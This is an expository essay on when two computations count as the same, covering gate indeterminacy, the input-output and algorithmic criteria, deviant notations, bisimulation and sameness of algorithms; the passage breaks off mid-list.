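# When Two Computations Count as the Same: Function, Structure, Interpretation and Use

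## What the question asks, and two logic gates that raise it

Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers all describe physical things as computing. A shop's till computes a total, and some neuroscientists describe cells in the visual cortex as computing a sum of the signals that reach them. These descriptions presuppose a standard for when two things compute the same thing. Philosophers discuss this standard under the name "individuation", meaning what makes a computation the one it is, and so the same as or different from another. They have not agreed on a standard, and the difficulty arises even with a single electronic component that has two inputs and one output.

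### Function, algorithm, automaton, implementation

A shopkeeper adds two prices, 47 and 38, with pencil and paper. The function being computed is addition. In mathematics, a function is a set of ordered pairs that matches each input with one output. Addition matches 47 and 38 with 85, 10 and 5 with 15, and so on without end. The set doesn't specify how to get from the prices to the total. For that the shopkeeper needs an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure. The shopkeeper adds the digits in the right-hand column, writes down the last digit of the sum, carries a 1 if the sum is ten or more, and moves left to the next column. A child who starts at 47 and counts up 38 steps computes the same function with a different algorithm.

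An automaton is an abstract machine defined by its states, its inputs and outputs, and its rules for moving between states. Column addition needs only two states, "nothing carried" and "one carried". To add 47 and 38, the automaton starts with nothing carried and works from right to left. Given 7 and 8, it outputs 5 and moves to "one carried". Given 4 and 3, it adds the carried 1, outputs 8, and returns to "nothing carried". The sum is 85.

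The automaton is defined without reference to pencil and paper. A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. On the shopkeeper's paper, the presence or absence of a small 1 above the column represents the automaton's state. A mechanical till could use a lever with two positions, and an electronic till could use a voltage. At a minimum, the physical states must correspond to the abstract ones so that the physical changes follow the automaton's rules. Philosophers dispute how much more implementation requires.

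The shopkeeper and the child compute the same function by different algorithms. The paper and the mechanical till share an algorithm but have almost nothing physical in common. In ordinary usage, we could probably call the computations in either pair "the same" or "different", which is why we need a theory of when two computations are the same.

### Three questions

It is easy to confuse the question of whether two computations are the same with the question of whether a system computes at all, or of how many runs of a computation there are. Shagrir (2022) begins *The Nature of Physical Computation* with the question of whether a system computes. He says that people readily describe laptops, smartphones and nervous systems as computing, but seldom describe stomachs, hurricanes or rocks that way, and that a theory of computation should explain the difference. As for counting runs, if two tills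 each add 47 and 38, there are two runs but one computation, in the sense that two copies of a novel are one book.

The identity question, which lies between these, is which computation a system performs, given that it computes. One can answer it without saying much about what computing is. Shagrir, for instance, argues that the difference between discrete digits and continuous quantities helps to sort computing systems into kinds but does little to separate them from systems that do not compute. In *Pluralism and Computational Individuation*, Curtis-Trudel (2019) splits the identity question in two, asking first which computing systems perform the same task and then which of those perform it in the same way. The shopkeeper and the counting child would count as performing the same task in different ways.

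### Gate G

A logic gate is a component whose output depends on its inputs according to a logical operation. Each input and output is either 1 or 0, or true or false, and functions over such values are called Boolean functions. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. OR is inclusive, so it gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate, G, by its voltages alone. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. The first three columns of the table show this physical behaviour. The last two translate each row into 1s and 0s, first with high voltage as 1, then with high voltage as 0.

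| Input 1 (V) | Input 2 (V) | Output (V) | High voltage means 1 | High voltage means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0.2–0.7 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND. The fifth is the truth table for OR, with its rows in an unusual order. Both columns describe the same circuit with the same physical behavior. But AND and OR are different functions, because AND sends 0 and 1 to 0, while OR sends them to 1.

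Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the table for AND gives the table for OR, so logicians call OR the dual function of AND. Most Boolean functions of several inputs also change under this exchange, but some functions do not. NOT still sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 after the exchange, so a gate for NOT is a gate for NOT under either convention.

The observation is about as old as the electronic computer. Fresco and colleagues credit an essentially similar example, from about 1950, to the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz. The ambiguity is harmless in engineering because a circuit's designer can decide what high voltage means, but nobody has done the same for a neuron. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Fresco and colleagues quote, wrote of the brain that there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult". Dennett was discussing a slightly different puzzle, about which physical changes count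 as input and which as interference, but his remark applies equally to gate G.

The current name for the phenomenon, computational indeterminacy, comes from Jack Copeland. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) describe it as the case in which a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which it actually computes. The table for G supports a slightly weaker claim, that the voltages fit two non-equivalent functions equally well. Something besides the voltages, such as the gate's surroundings, its use or what its states represent, might still determine which function G computes.

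### A gate with three levels

Shagrir describes a second kind of gate, which responds differently to three ranges of voltage: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). When both inputs are high, the output is high. When both are low, the output is low. In every other case, the output is in the middle range. To treat this as an ordinary two-valued gate, we have to group the middle range with either the low or the high range. In both right-hand columns, higher voltages count as 1 and lower ones as 0, and the columns differ only in whether the middle range counts as 1 or 0.

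| Input 1 (V) | Input 2 (V) | Output (V) | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 7–10 | 7–10 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7–10 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7–10 | 0–3 | 4–6 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4–6 | 7–10 | 4–6 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 | 0–3 | 4–6 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0–3 | 7–10 | 4–6 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
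| 0–3 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate is an AND gate if we group the middle range with the low one, and an OR gate if we group it with the high one. If we keep all three ranges separate, it computes a three-valued function that is neither AND nor OR.

There is very little room for trickery in how the voltages are grouped. Each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together, at the same terminals and the same moments, which is how engineers build bits anyway. The gate's behaviour also rules out some groupings. Suppose low and high formed one type and the middle range formed the other. Two high inputs give a high output, while a high input and a low one give a middle output, so the same pair of input types would lead to two different output types, and the grouping would not define a function. Both groupings in the table avoid this problem.

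The three-level gate differs from gate G, although the duality of AND and OR can make them look alike. A variant from Shagrir shows the difference. Its output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If the middle range is grouped with low, the gate computes XOR, the exclusive "or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If the middle range is grouped with high, the gate computes ordinary OR. Exchanging 0 and 1 turns OR into AND, not XOR, so reversing the values cannot turn one description into the other.

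### Grouping and interpretation

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, conclude that describing a physical system as computing involves two choices, which earlier writers had conflated. The first, the grouping, is which physical states count as the same state for the purposes of the computation. The second, the interpretation, is what each type of state stands for, such as true, false or a number. Gate G has an obvious grouping but leaves the interpretation open. The three-level gate leaves the grouping open even if everyone agrees that higher voltages mean 1.

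A grouping and an interpretation together make a labelling. The three-level gate has two workable groupings into two types, each with two interpretations. This gives four labellings, two of which yield AND and two OR. Fresco and colleagues require a labelling to be consistent. Without a rule like this, one could turn G from an AND gate into a "not both" gate by reversing the meaning of its output voltages but not its input voltages. They also say that the underlying list of physical inputs and outputs is not open to choice, because it is a scientific hypothesis about the system and can be tested by measurement.

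Both choices also arise for devices other than gates. A slide rule physically adds lengths, but its user reads off a product because its makers mark the lengths on a logarithmic scale. Papayannopoulos and colleagues give a numerical example in which changing only the interpretation turns addition into multiplication. If we read every number *x* in an adder's table as 2 to the power *x*, the row in which 2 and 3 give 5 becomes the row in which 4 and 8 give 32.

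They also describe a box that leaves both choices open. Its input voltages fall into three narrow bands between 0 and 0.9 volts, and its output voltage is the product of the two inputs. If we group all voltages above half a volt into one type and all those below into another, the box is an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on which type means true. If we instead distinguish voltages as finely as the instruments allow, the box multiplies, or adds if we read the voltages through their logarithms.

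Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, calls the grouping a "realization function" and the assignment of values an "interpretation function", as Shagrir explains in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. The values are numbers and truth values, the mathematical content of a state. Egan distinguishes this from what a state may represent in the world, such as pressure on a surface, which we can call its worldly content. Somebody could know that a voltage stands for 1 without knowing whether the 1 has to do with pressure, prices or anything else.

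Not everyone thinks both choices matter. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, report that Gualtiero Piccinini, a leading defender of a mechanistic account of computation, regards exchanging the labels in gate G as something the observer does, which changes neither how the system works nor what it can do. He thinks the real problem is finding the correct grouping. This objection has some force against gate G, because the two readings group the voltages in exactly the same way. It does not apply to the three-level gate, where a middle voltage and a low one count as the same input on one description and as different inputs on the other.

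Whether a larger device is an adder can depend on how the middle range is grouped, which the device's voltages don't determine. An AND gate and an XOR gate that receive the same two inputs add two one-digit binary numbers, with AND giving the carried digit and XOR giving the ones digit. Shagrir builds this adder from the two three-level gates above. When both inputs are 8 volts, one gate's output is high and the other's is in the middle range. If the middle range is grouped with low, the device has taken 1 and 1 and produced 10, which is two in binary, so it has added. If the middle range is grouped with high, both gates are OR gates and the device has produced 11, so it has not added.

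Another of Shagrir's gates gives a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when at least one input is low, and a middle-range output otherwise. It computes AND whether the middle range is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. When both inputs are in the middle range, the same physical event takes 0 and 0 to 0 on the first grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 on the second. Knowing that the gate computes AND does not settle whether this event is one run of AND or two.

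### The rival criteria

Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which computation a system performs. By the simplest, two systems perform the same computation when they compute the same function, that is, when the same inputs give the same outputs, whatever happens in between. A stricter criterion also requires the same algorithm or the same sequence of states. By that criterion, the shopkeeper and the counting child perform different computations.

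Others identify computations by physical causal structure. Piccinini and other defenders of the mechanistic view hold that a system's functional organisation fixes its computation without appeal to representation. Egan writes in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts about a gate's response to different voltages are enough to determine its computation, without appeal to content. Shagrir uses the three-level gate to defend the semantic view, which holds that what the states represent helps fix the computation. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal to teleological function, which is what a part or system is for. Their criterion is wide where necessary, meaning that it may draw on a system's surroundings or history, whereas a narrow criterion uses only facts inside the system.

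Curtis-Trudel holds that a system has a single computational identity relative to a labelling scheme that someone has fixed. The most permissive view is that a system computes everything that anyone can read it as computing. On that view, gate G computes both AND and OR, so there is no need to choose between them.

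## Identity by inputs and outputs

By the simplest criterion, two computations are the same if and only if they compute the same function, so the shopkeeper and the counting child perform the same computation. Logicians call two programs that compute the same function extensionally equivalent.

A program can run forever on some inputs without producing an output. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithms, equivalence of* allows for this by defining two programs as equivalent if, for every input, either both give the same value or neither gives any.

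### The case for the criterion

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can achieve, already classifies procedures by their inputs and outputs. In the 1930s several logicians tried to define exactly which functions on the natural numbers a person could compute by following rules. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, while others used systems of equations. The steps of a Turing machine look nothing like derivations from equations, but both approaches yield the same functions, which logicians call recursive. Stating this agreement requires comparing the functions and ignoring the steps. Church's thesis, named after Alonzo Church, is the claim that the recursive functions are all the functions on the natural numbers that anyone can compute by a mechanical procedure.

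Programmers use a similar standard when they translate a payroll program into another language and check that it pays each employee the same amount as before. The new program can pass this check even if it stores its data differently and runs on different hardware.

In cognitive science, naming the function a system computes can also be explanatory. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes a common strategy that she calls function-theoretic explanation. The theorist names a mathematical function that a system computes, then shows how computing it in the animal's normal surroundings amounts to seeing, reaching or finding the way home. In one of her examples, people can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain probably keeps some memory of the eyes' position. On the theory Egan discusses, a network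 in the brainstem integrates brief signals about the eyes' velocity, keeping a running total that gives their position. Knowing this helps us make sense of a long list of inputs and outputs and predict outputs that nobody has measured yet.

*How to think about mental content* (Egan, 2013) discusses another example, the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision. According to Marr, an early stage of the visual system takes the light intensity at each point of the image and applies a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part blurs the image slightly to remove noise. The Laplacian part, a sum of second derivatives, changes sign where brightness changes most steeply, which is often at the edge of an object. Egan holds that this mathematical description is what distinguishes the mechanism from other computational mechanisms. The mechanism would compute the same function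 inside an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved so differently that the function didn't help with seeing.

Very different things can also compute the same function. To reach for a cup, the brain may subtract the hand's position from the cup's. A mariner who knows the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and a buried treasure can use the same vector subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

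Egan writes in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a complete computational account specifies the algorithm, the structures it works on and the neural matter that realises them, as well as the function computed. Her work is good evidence that the function a system computes is worth knowing, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that two systems with the same function never differ computationally.

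### Two ways to sort a list

Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, puts it first, finds the smallest of the rest, puts it second, and so on. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, both return 1, 2, 4, 5. Selection sort begins by searching the whole list for the 1, while merge sort turns 5, 2 into 2, 5 and 4, 1 into 1, 4, and then merges them.

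Selection sort makes far more comparisons than merge sort on long lists. For a list of 1,000 numbers, selection sort makes 999 comparisons to find the smallest, 998 to find the next, and so on down to 1, for a total of 499,500. Merge sort needs about ten rounds of merging with fewer than 1,000 comparisons in each, so fewer than 10,000 in all. If the list doubles in length, selection sort takes about four times as long and merge sort only a little more than twice as long.

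These two methods are one computation under the input-output criterion. A defender of the criterion can accept this and use "computation" for what a system does and "algorithm" for how it does it. This usage is reasonable and fits Curtis-Trudel's distinction between performing the same task and performing it in the same way. But it means that much of what computer scientists study, including why one program finishes in a second and another takes all night, concerns differences within a single computation. Adding the running time to the output would separate the two methods, but then the same program would perform a different computation on a faster laptop.

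### A table of answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. His machine holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up stored replies. Its programmers list every remark a person could begin with and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for every remark that could follow each reply, and continue until they have covered the hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the matching branch of this tree and prints the reply. (In another version the machine picks at random among stored conversations, so it doesn't compute one fixed function.) Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

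Suppose another program reasons about what people type and happens to give exactly the replies in the tree. By the input-output criterion, the table and the reasoner perform the same computation. If Block is right, only the reasoner is intelligent. Anyone who thinks intelligence depends on performing the right computation therefore needs a finer criterion.

Block considers the objection that such a table is impossibly large. An hour's conversation would take roughly 100 sentences, each chosen from about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful ones. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the example differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than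 its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

A much smaller table is enough for the question of whether two computations are the same. A printed list of the hundred products of one-digit numbers gives the same answers as a routine that multiplies those numbers by repeated addition. Looking up 7 times 8 and adding 8 seven times are clearly different processes, whether or not either is intelligent.

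A defender might reply that the routine, unlike the table, would give the right answer for larger numbers if it had enough memory. But every physical device has limits, and we idealise when we say that a till with an eight-digit display adds, since it matches addition only up to 99,999,999. To say what a device would do with more memory, we have to know something about how it works inside. Block makes the same point about conversation. He grants that people, suitably idealised, could probably converse without limit and that his machine couldn't, but he notes that describing the idealisation means distinguishing memory from the mechanisms that process language. The defender can therefore distinguish the table from the routine only by considering how they work inside, because their actual inputs and outputs are the same.

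### Rice's theorem

There is also no general method for finding out whether two programs compute the same function. This is because no procedure solves every case of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) gives the standard argument. If such a procedure existed, we could write a program, q, that takes the text of any program p, runs for ever if p would stop when given its own text, and stops if p would run for ever. Given its own text, q would then stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

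A general test for whether two programs compute the same function would solve the halting problem. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and prints 0 if p stops. This program computes the same function as one that immediately prints 0 if and only if p stops on x, so we could use the test to find out whether p stops.

Rice's theorem generalises this to any property that depends only on which function a program computes, such as giving 0 for every input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

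This does not refute the input-output criterion, because a standard of sameness need not come with a method for checking it. Program p either stops on x or doesn't, even if we never find out which, so the two programs in the example either are equivalent or aren't. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every pair of programs. We can still prove that selection sort and merge sort compute the same function by proving that each one sorts. If two programs always stop, running both on every input in turn will eventually reveal any difference between them, but it will never establish that there is none.

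Some other relations between programs are easier to check. Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the example of Yanov schemes, simplified programs for which a procedure can decide whether two schemes allow the same sequences of operations. Ease of checking may be a reason to use such a relation in practice, but it is a poor reason to think that the relation is what makes two computations the same.

### One operation on strings, several functions on numbers

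A harder problem for the criterion is that machines handle numerals, not numbers. Numerals are strings of symbols, and somebody has to say which number each string stands for.

A machine that adds "0" to the end of any string of 0s and 1s will turn "101" into "1010". If the strings are read as binary numerals, it has turned 5 into 10. In base three it has turned 10 into 30, and in decimal 101 into 1,010. As the University of Utah's *Binary Arithmetic* (2017) explains, each place in a numeral is worth a power of the base. Adding a 0 at the end moves every digit one place to the left, which multiplies the number by the base. The same operation on strings therefore doubles numbers, triples them or multiplies them by ten, depending on the notation.

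Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, gives an example that uses only textbook conventions. A Turing machine doubles the number of strokes on its tape. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. Some textbooks use *n* + 1 strokes for *n*, so that a single stroke can stand for zero, and under that convention the machine computes 2*n* + 1. Others use *n* + 1 strokes for an input and *n* strokes for an output, and under that convention it computes 2*n* + 2. Given the number 3, the machine returns 6, 7 or 8, depending on the convention.

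The appended-zero machine would compute just one function if we compared functions on strings and left numbers out. But a calculator that works in binary and a till that works in decimal would then perform different computations when they add, because they take in and give out different strings. The mariner and the motor cortex would have even less in common. The criterion's main attraction was that it let us ignore the medium, which we can do only if we treat numbers, rather than numerals, as the inputs and outputs.

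Describing inputs and outputs as strings also involves choices. Rescorla thinks strings are safer than numbers, because a string of three strokes has an intrinsic connection to its written examples, while a number has no such connection to any particular numeral. This is plausible for ink on paper but less so for voltages, since the three-level gate shows that even which symbol a voltage counts as can depend on how we group voltages.

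### Acceptable and deviant notations

A notation, in this sense, is an interpretation that assigns numbers to strings. If any assignment were allowed, machines could compute functions that are uncomputable in standard computability theory. For example, all programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some of them stop when given their own text as input, and no procedure can sort these from the rest. The programs that stop have the numbers *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the others have the numbers *b*<sub>0</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Suppose a notation uses the even numerals 0, 2, 4 and so on for the *a*s in order, and the odd numerals 1, 3, 5 and so on for the *b*s. A machine could then determine whether a program stops on its own text by checking whether the numeral that stands for the program's number is even.

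Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability*, describe several tricks of this kind, by which a Turing machine "solves" the halting problem. In the example above, all the difficulty has moved into the notation, because there is no general method for working out which numeral stands for a given program. Counting only functions that are computable in every notation doesn't help, because it leaves almost none. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro proved that the only such functions are those that, apart from finitely many inputs, always give the same value or always return the input unchanged.

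*Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels 2022) defends Shapiro's own proposal that a notation is acceptable if and only if there is a procedure for getting from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next one. Binary, decimal and Roman numerals meet this condition. The deviant notation fails it, because otherwise we could find out whether program 17 stops by starting at the numeral for 0, counting up 17 times, and checking whether the result was even. The same method would work for every other program.

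Rescorla instead requires a mechanical procedure for determining which number a numeral stands for. This also excludes the deviant notation, but Rescorla argues that it makes Turing's analysis circular, because the analysis would then explain what it is to compute functions on numbers by appeal to computable notations. Choosing one notation, such as strokes, avoids the circularity but leaves out people who calculate in other notations. Rescorla accepts Church's thesis but objects to the claim that Turing's work tells us what "computable" means for functions on numbers.

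In *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2010) defend Turing against this charge. They rely on the thesis that any numerical calculation a person can do can also be done with strokes. Rescorla has answered that someone may understand one notation and not another, and that strokes are nearly useless for large numbers. The fourth power of 52, for example, would take more than seven million strokes. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels reply that computability theory already ignores limits on time, paper and attention, and that strokes have a special status because a row of them shows directly how many there are. Shapiro's test also looks less circular than Rescorla's, because it requires only a procedure on strings, and Rescorla grants that Turing may have successfully analysed such procedures.

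Even if Shapiro's test for acceptable notations is right about which functions are computable, it doesn't determine which function a given machine computes. Binary, base three and decimal are all acceptable, and the machine that appends a zero computes a different function in each. To decide whether two machines compute the same function, we also have to choose among the acceptable notations.

Egan's account includes such a choice. On her view, to describe a system as computing a function is to treat its inputs and outputs as standing for the function's arguments and values. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she argues that the mathematical description captures a real property of the system, the causal organisation behind some capacity, so the observer doesn't invent the function. Shagrir objects that a single causal organisation, such as gate G's, can fit both AND and OR. Egan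 (2012) had already argued that strange mappings don't make computational explanation trivial, as long as we consider how the system uses the computation to exercise a capacity. On that approach, the appended-zero machine doubles numbers if it sits inside a binary calculator, and multiplies them by ten if a shop uses it to convert prices from ten-cent coins into cents.

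## Identity by algorithm and sequence of states

Selection sort and merge sort return the same sorted lists. To count them as different computations, we need a criterion that depends on the steps between input and output. Computer scientists have several, which differ in how closely the descriptions of two machines have to match. Each description is a set of states with labelled transitions between them, where each label names an action such as reading a symbol. How a physical object comes to fit such a description is a separate question.

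### Traces, bisimulation and isomorphism

The weakest of these criteria requires only that two machines have the same traces. A trace is a sequence of actions that a machine can perform from its starting state. Consider two machines that read 0s and 1s and keep a light on whenever the number of 1s so far is even. One has two states, Even and Odd, and changes state at every 1. The other has four states, numbered 0 to 3. At every 1 it moves to the next state, going from 3 back to 0, and its light is on in states 0 and 2. The table shows both machines reading 1101.

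| Symbol read | Two-state checker | Four-state checker | Light on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Even | 0 | on |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | off |
| 1 | Even | 2 | on |
| 0 | Even | 2 | on |
| 1 | Odd | 3 | off |

If a light that is on at the end means "accept", the machines accept the same strings. Somebody who saw only the symbols and the light could never tell the machines apart, so they have the same traces.

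Whether two programs have the same traces depends on what we count as an action. If a sorting program's only actions are taking in a list and returning it sorted, selection sort and merge sort have the same traces. If every comparison is also an action, their traces differ. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, both first compare 5 with 2, but selection sort then compares 2 with 4, while merge sort compares 4 with 1.

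Two machines can also have the same traces but behave differently when one of them is partly random. On one drinks machine, Menu, both the tea button and the coffee button work after a customer inserts a coin. On another, Lottery, only one of the buttons works, chosen at random. In the notation of process algebra, Menu is a.(b+c) and Lottery is a.b+a.c, where a is the coin, b is tea, c is coffee, the dot means "then" and the plus means "or". Both machines can produce coin-tea and coin-coffee, and nothing longer, so they have the same traces. But a customer who wants coffee can always get it from Menu and only sometimes from Lottery.

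Bisimulation distinguishes the Menu machine from the Lottery machine. *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (van Glabbeek, 2020) defines a bisimulation as a pairing of states in which, whenever an action can lead from one state in a pair to a new state, the same action can lead from the other to a state paired with that new one. Two machines are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states. After the coin, the Menu machine is in a state that allows both drinks. The Lottery machine has no such state, so the two aren't bisimilar. The parity checkers are bisimilar, because we can pair Even with both 0 and 2, and Odd with both 1 and 3.

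Isomorphism is stricter still, because it requires a one-to-one matching of states that preserves the starting state, the transitions and the outputs. Isomorphic machines therefore differ at most in the names of their states. Renaming Even and Odd as Red and Blue, for example, gives an isomorphic machine. The two parity checkers are bisimilar, but they aren't isomorphic because one has twice as many states as the other. The larger one also records whether the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by four, and isomorphism counts this as a difference in the computation even though the machine's light never depends on it.

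Isomorphic machines are always bisimilar, and bisimilar machines always have the same traces. Many other relations lie between traces and bisimulation. Van Glabbeek's survey *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I* distinguishes fifteen equivalences for a common class of processes and motivates several with imaginary experiments in which someone presses a machine's buttons.

Some of these experiments are more realistic than others. Suppose two machines each take a coin, wait for the customer to press a single button, and then deliver tea or coffee at random. One chooses the drink when the coin drops, the other when the customer presses the button. The machines aren't bisimilar, but no customer could detect the difference by buying drinks, since every purchase starts afresh. An experimenter would have to copy a machine just after the coin dropped and press the button on each copy. If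 the machine had already chosen the drink, every copy would deliver the same one. Van Glabbeek notes that one may think it unrealistic to assume that anyone can copy a machine mid-run, and so think that bisimulation draws unjustified distinctions.

Two deterministic machines, in which the current state and action fix the next state, are bisimilar exactly when they have the same traces. After any sequence of actions, each machine can be in only one state, so we can pair the states that the two machines reach after the same sequence. If the machines have the same traces, paired states allow the same actions, and these lead to further paired states, so the pairing is a bisimulation. Most ordinary programs are deterministic, so bisimulation distinguishes them no more finely than traces do, even though it relates their internal states. To distinguish two such programs by how they work, we have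 to count more of their internal steps as actions or require something closer to isomorphism.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm with the same basic operations. For example, a weakly equivalent model of a person doing arithmetic gives the same answers as the person. Pylyshyn thought this was not enough to explain how people think, because a model could reach those answers by an unrelated method, such as, in the extreme case, looking them up in a table of stored replies like Block's.

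Response times are one kind of evidence about which steps a person follows. A child who adds by counting up needs 12 steps for 41 + 12 and 38 steps for 41 + 38. A child who adds in columns works through two columns in each sum, and neither sum requires carrying. If the second sum takes a child about three times as long as the first, the child is probably counting up.

This inference assumes that counting up by one is a basic operation that takes about the same time whenever the child performs it. Pylyshyn called a system's fixed stock of basic operations its functional architecture. He proposed that if an operation changes with what a person believes or wants, it isn't part of that architecture. So we can judge whether two systems are strongly equivalent only after we have settled what counts as a single step in each.

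### The argument that "same algorithm" is not an equivalence relation

Computer scientists often call algorithms the same or different without any such preliminaries. For instance, they would say that two students who write different merge sort programs have implemented the same algorithm. The natural way to make this precise is to find an equivalence relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. An equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if A is related to B, then B is related to A) and transitive (if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C). Identity has all three properties, so a relation that lacked one of them could not be sameness of algorithm.

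Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion of sameness between algorithms. The logician Richard Shore had asked for such a relation in a list of problems he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". The paper considers only deterministic programs that do a limited amount of work at each step. This restriction strengthens the argument, because a relation that worked for all programs would also work for these.

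Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats. Starting from 34 and 12, the remainders are 10, 2 and 0, so the answer is 2. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which here takes seven subtractions. Another version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple, and needs only two divisions here because 34 is 2 away from 36. A further version works on polynomials. Mathematicians call all of these the Euclidean algorithm, but a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only Euclid's own version.

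Blass and colleagues give several more cases on which competent people could disagree. Two programs may do the same calculations but format the results differently, and the formatting may itself take a lot of work. One program may sort numbers upwards and another downwards. Quicksort picks one item from a list, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and then sorts each part in the same way. People could disagree about whether a version that picks the median of three items is the same algorithm as one that picks the first item.

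Whether two programs use the same algorithm can also depend on what the programs are for. Suppose one program computes *g* and another computes *f*, both quickly and with very little memory, and we want *f*(*g*(*x*)). We can compute *g*(*x*) once and store it for the program for *f* to use. This is fast but may need a lot of memory. Or we can rerun the program for *g* whenever the program for *f* needs another character of *g*(*x*), which saves memory but takes much longer. A programmer with tight limits on time or memory will call these different algorithms, while one without such limits may call the difference an implementation detail.

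Blass and colleagues use the cases of disagreement and of differing purposes to argue that there is no single relation to capture. They then fix one person and one purpose and ask whether that person's judgements form an equivalence relation.

Reflexivity, the requirement that every program express the same algorithm as itself, depends on the programming language. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method can become the same program. If they are different algorithms, that program expresses both, and it isn't clear that reflexivity holds for it. Blass and colleagues avoid this problem by using abstract state machines, Gurevich's notation in which any operation, including division, can be a single step.

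An abstract state machine specifies the result of a step but not how to reach it. Suppose one program can ask 63 yes-or-no questions and looks up the answers to six of them, with each lookup depending on the previous answer. Another program looks up all 63 answers and finds the result in a list of 2<sup>63</sup> cases. If each program does this in a single step, Blass and colleagues count them as the same algorithm. Anyone who cares about the number of lookups must write the programs to record every lookup, so that they count as different algorithms.

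Symmetry fails only in casual speech. Someone working through a long program may say that it is just Euclid's algorithm, but nobody would say that Euclid's algorithm is just this program. Blass and colleagues don't pursue this objection, because the speaker would probably admit to meaning that the program implements the algorithm.

They think the real difficulty is transitivity. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks. He sorts each stack by inserting one paper at a time, then merges the stacks in pairs. This is merge sort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but for any given pile of papers, enough such changes turn merge sort into insertion sort.

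The other examples work in the same way:

- Quicksort often leaves short stretches of a list for insertion sort to finish. As the permitted length grows, quicksort turns into insertion sort.
- Quicksort can choose its first dividing item as the median of three items, then five, then seven, until it has to find the median of the whole list before it starts.
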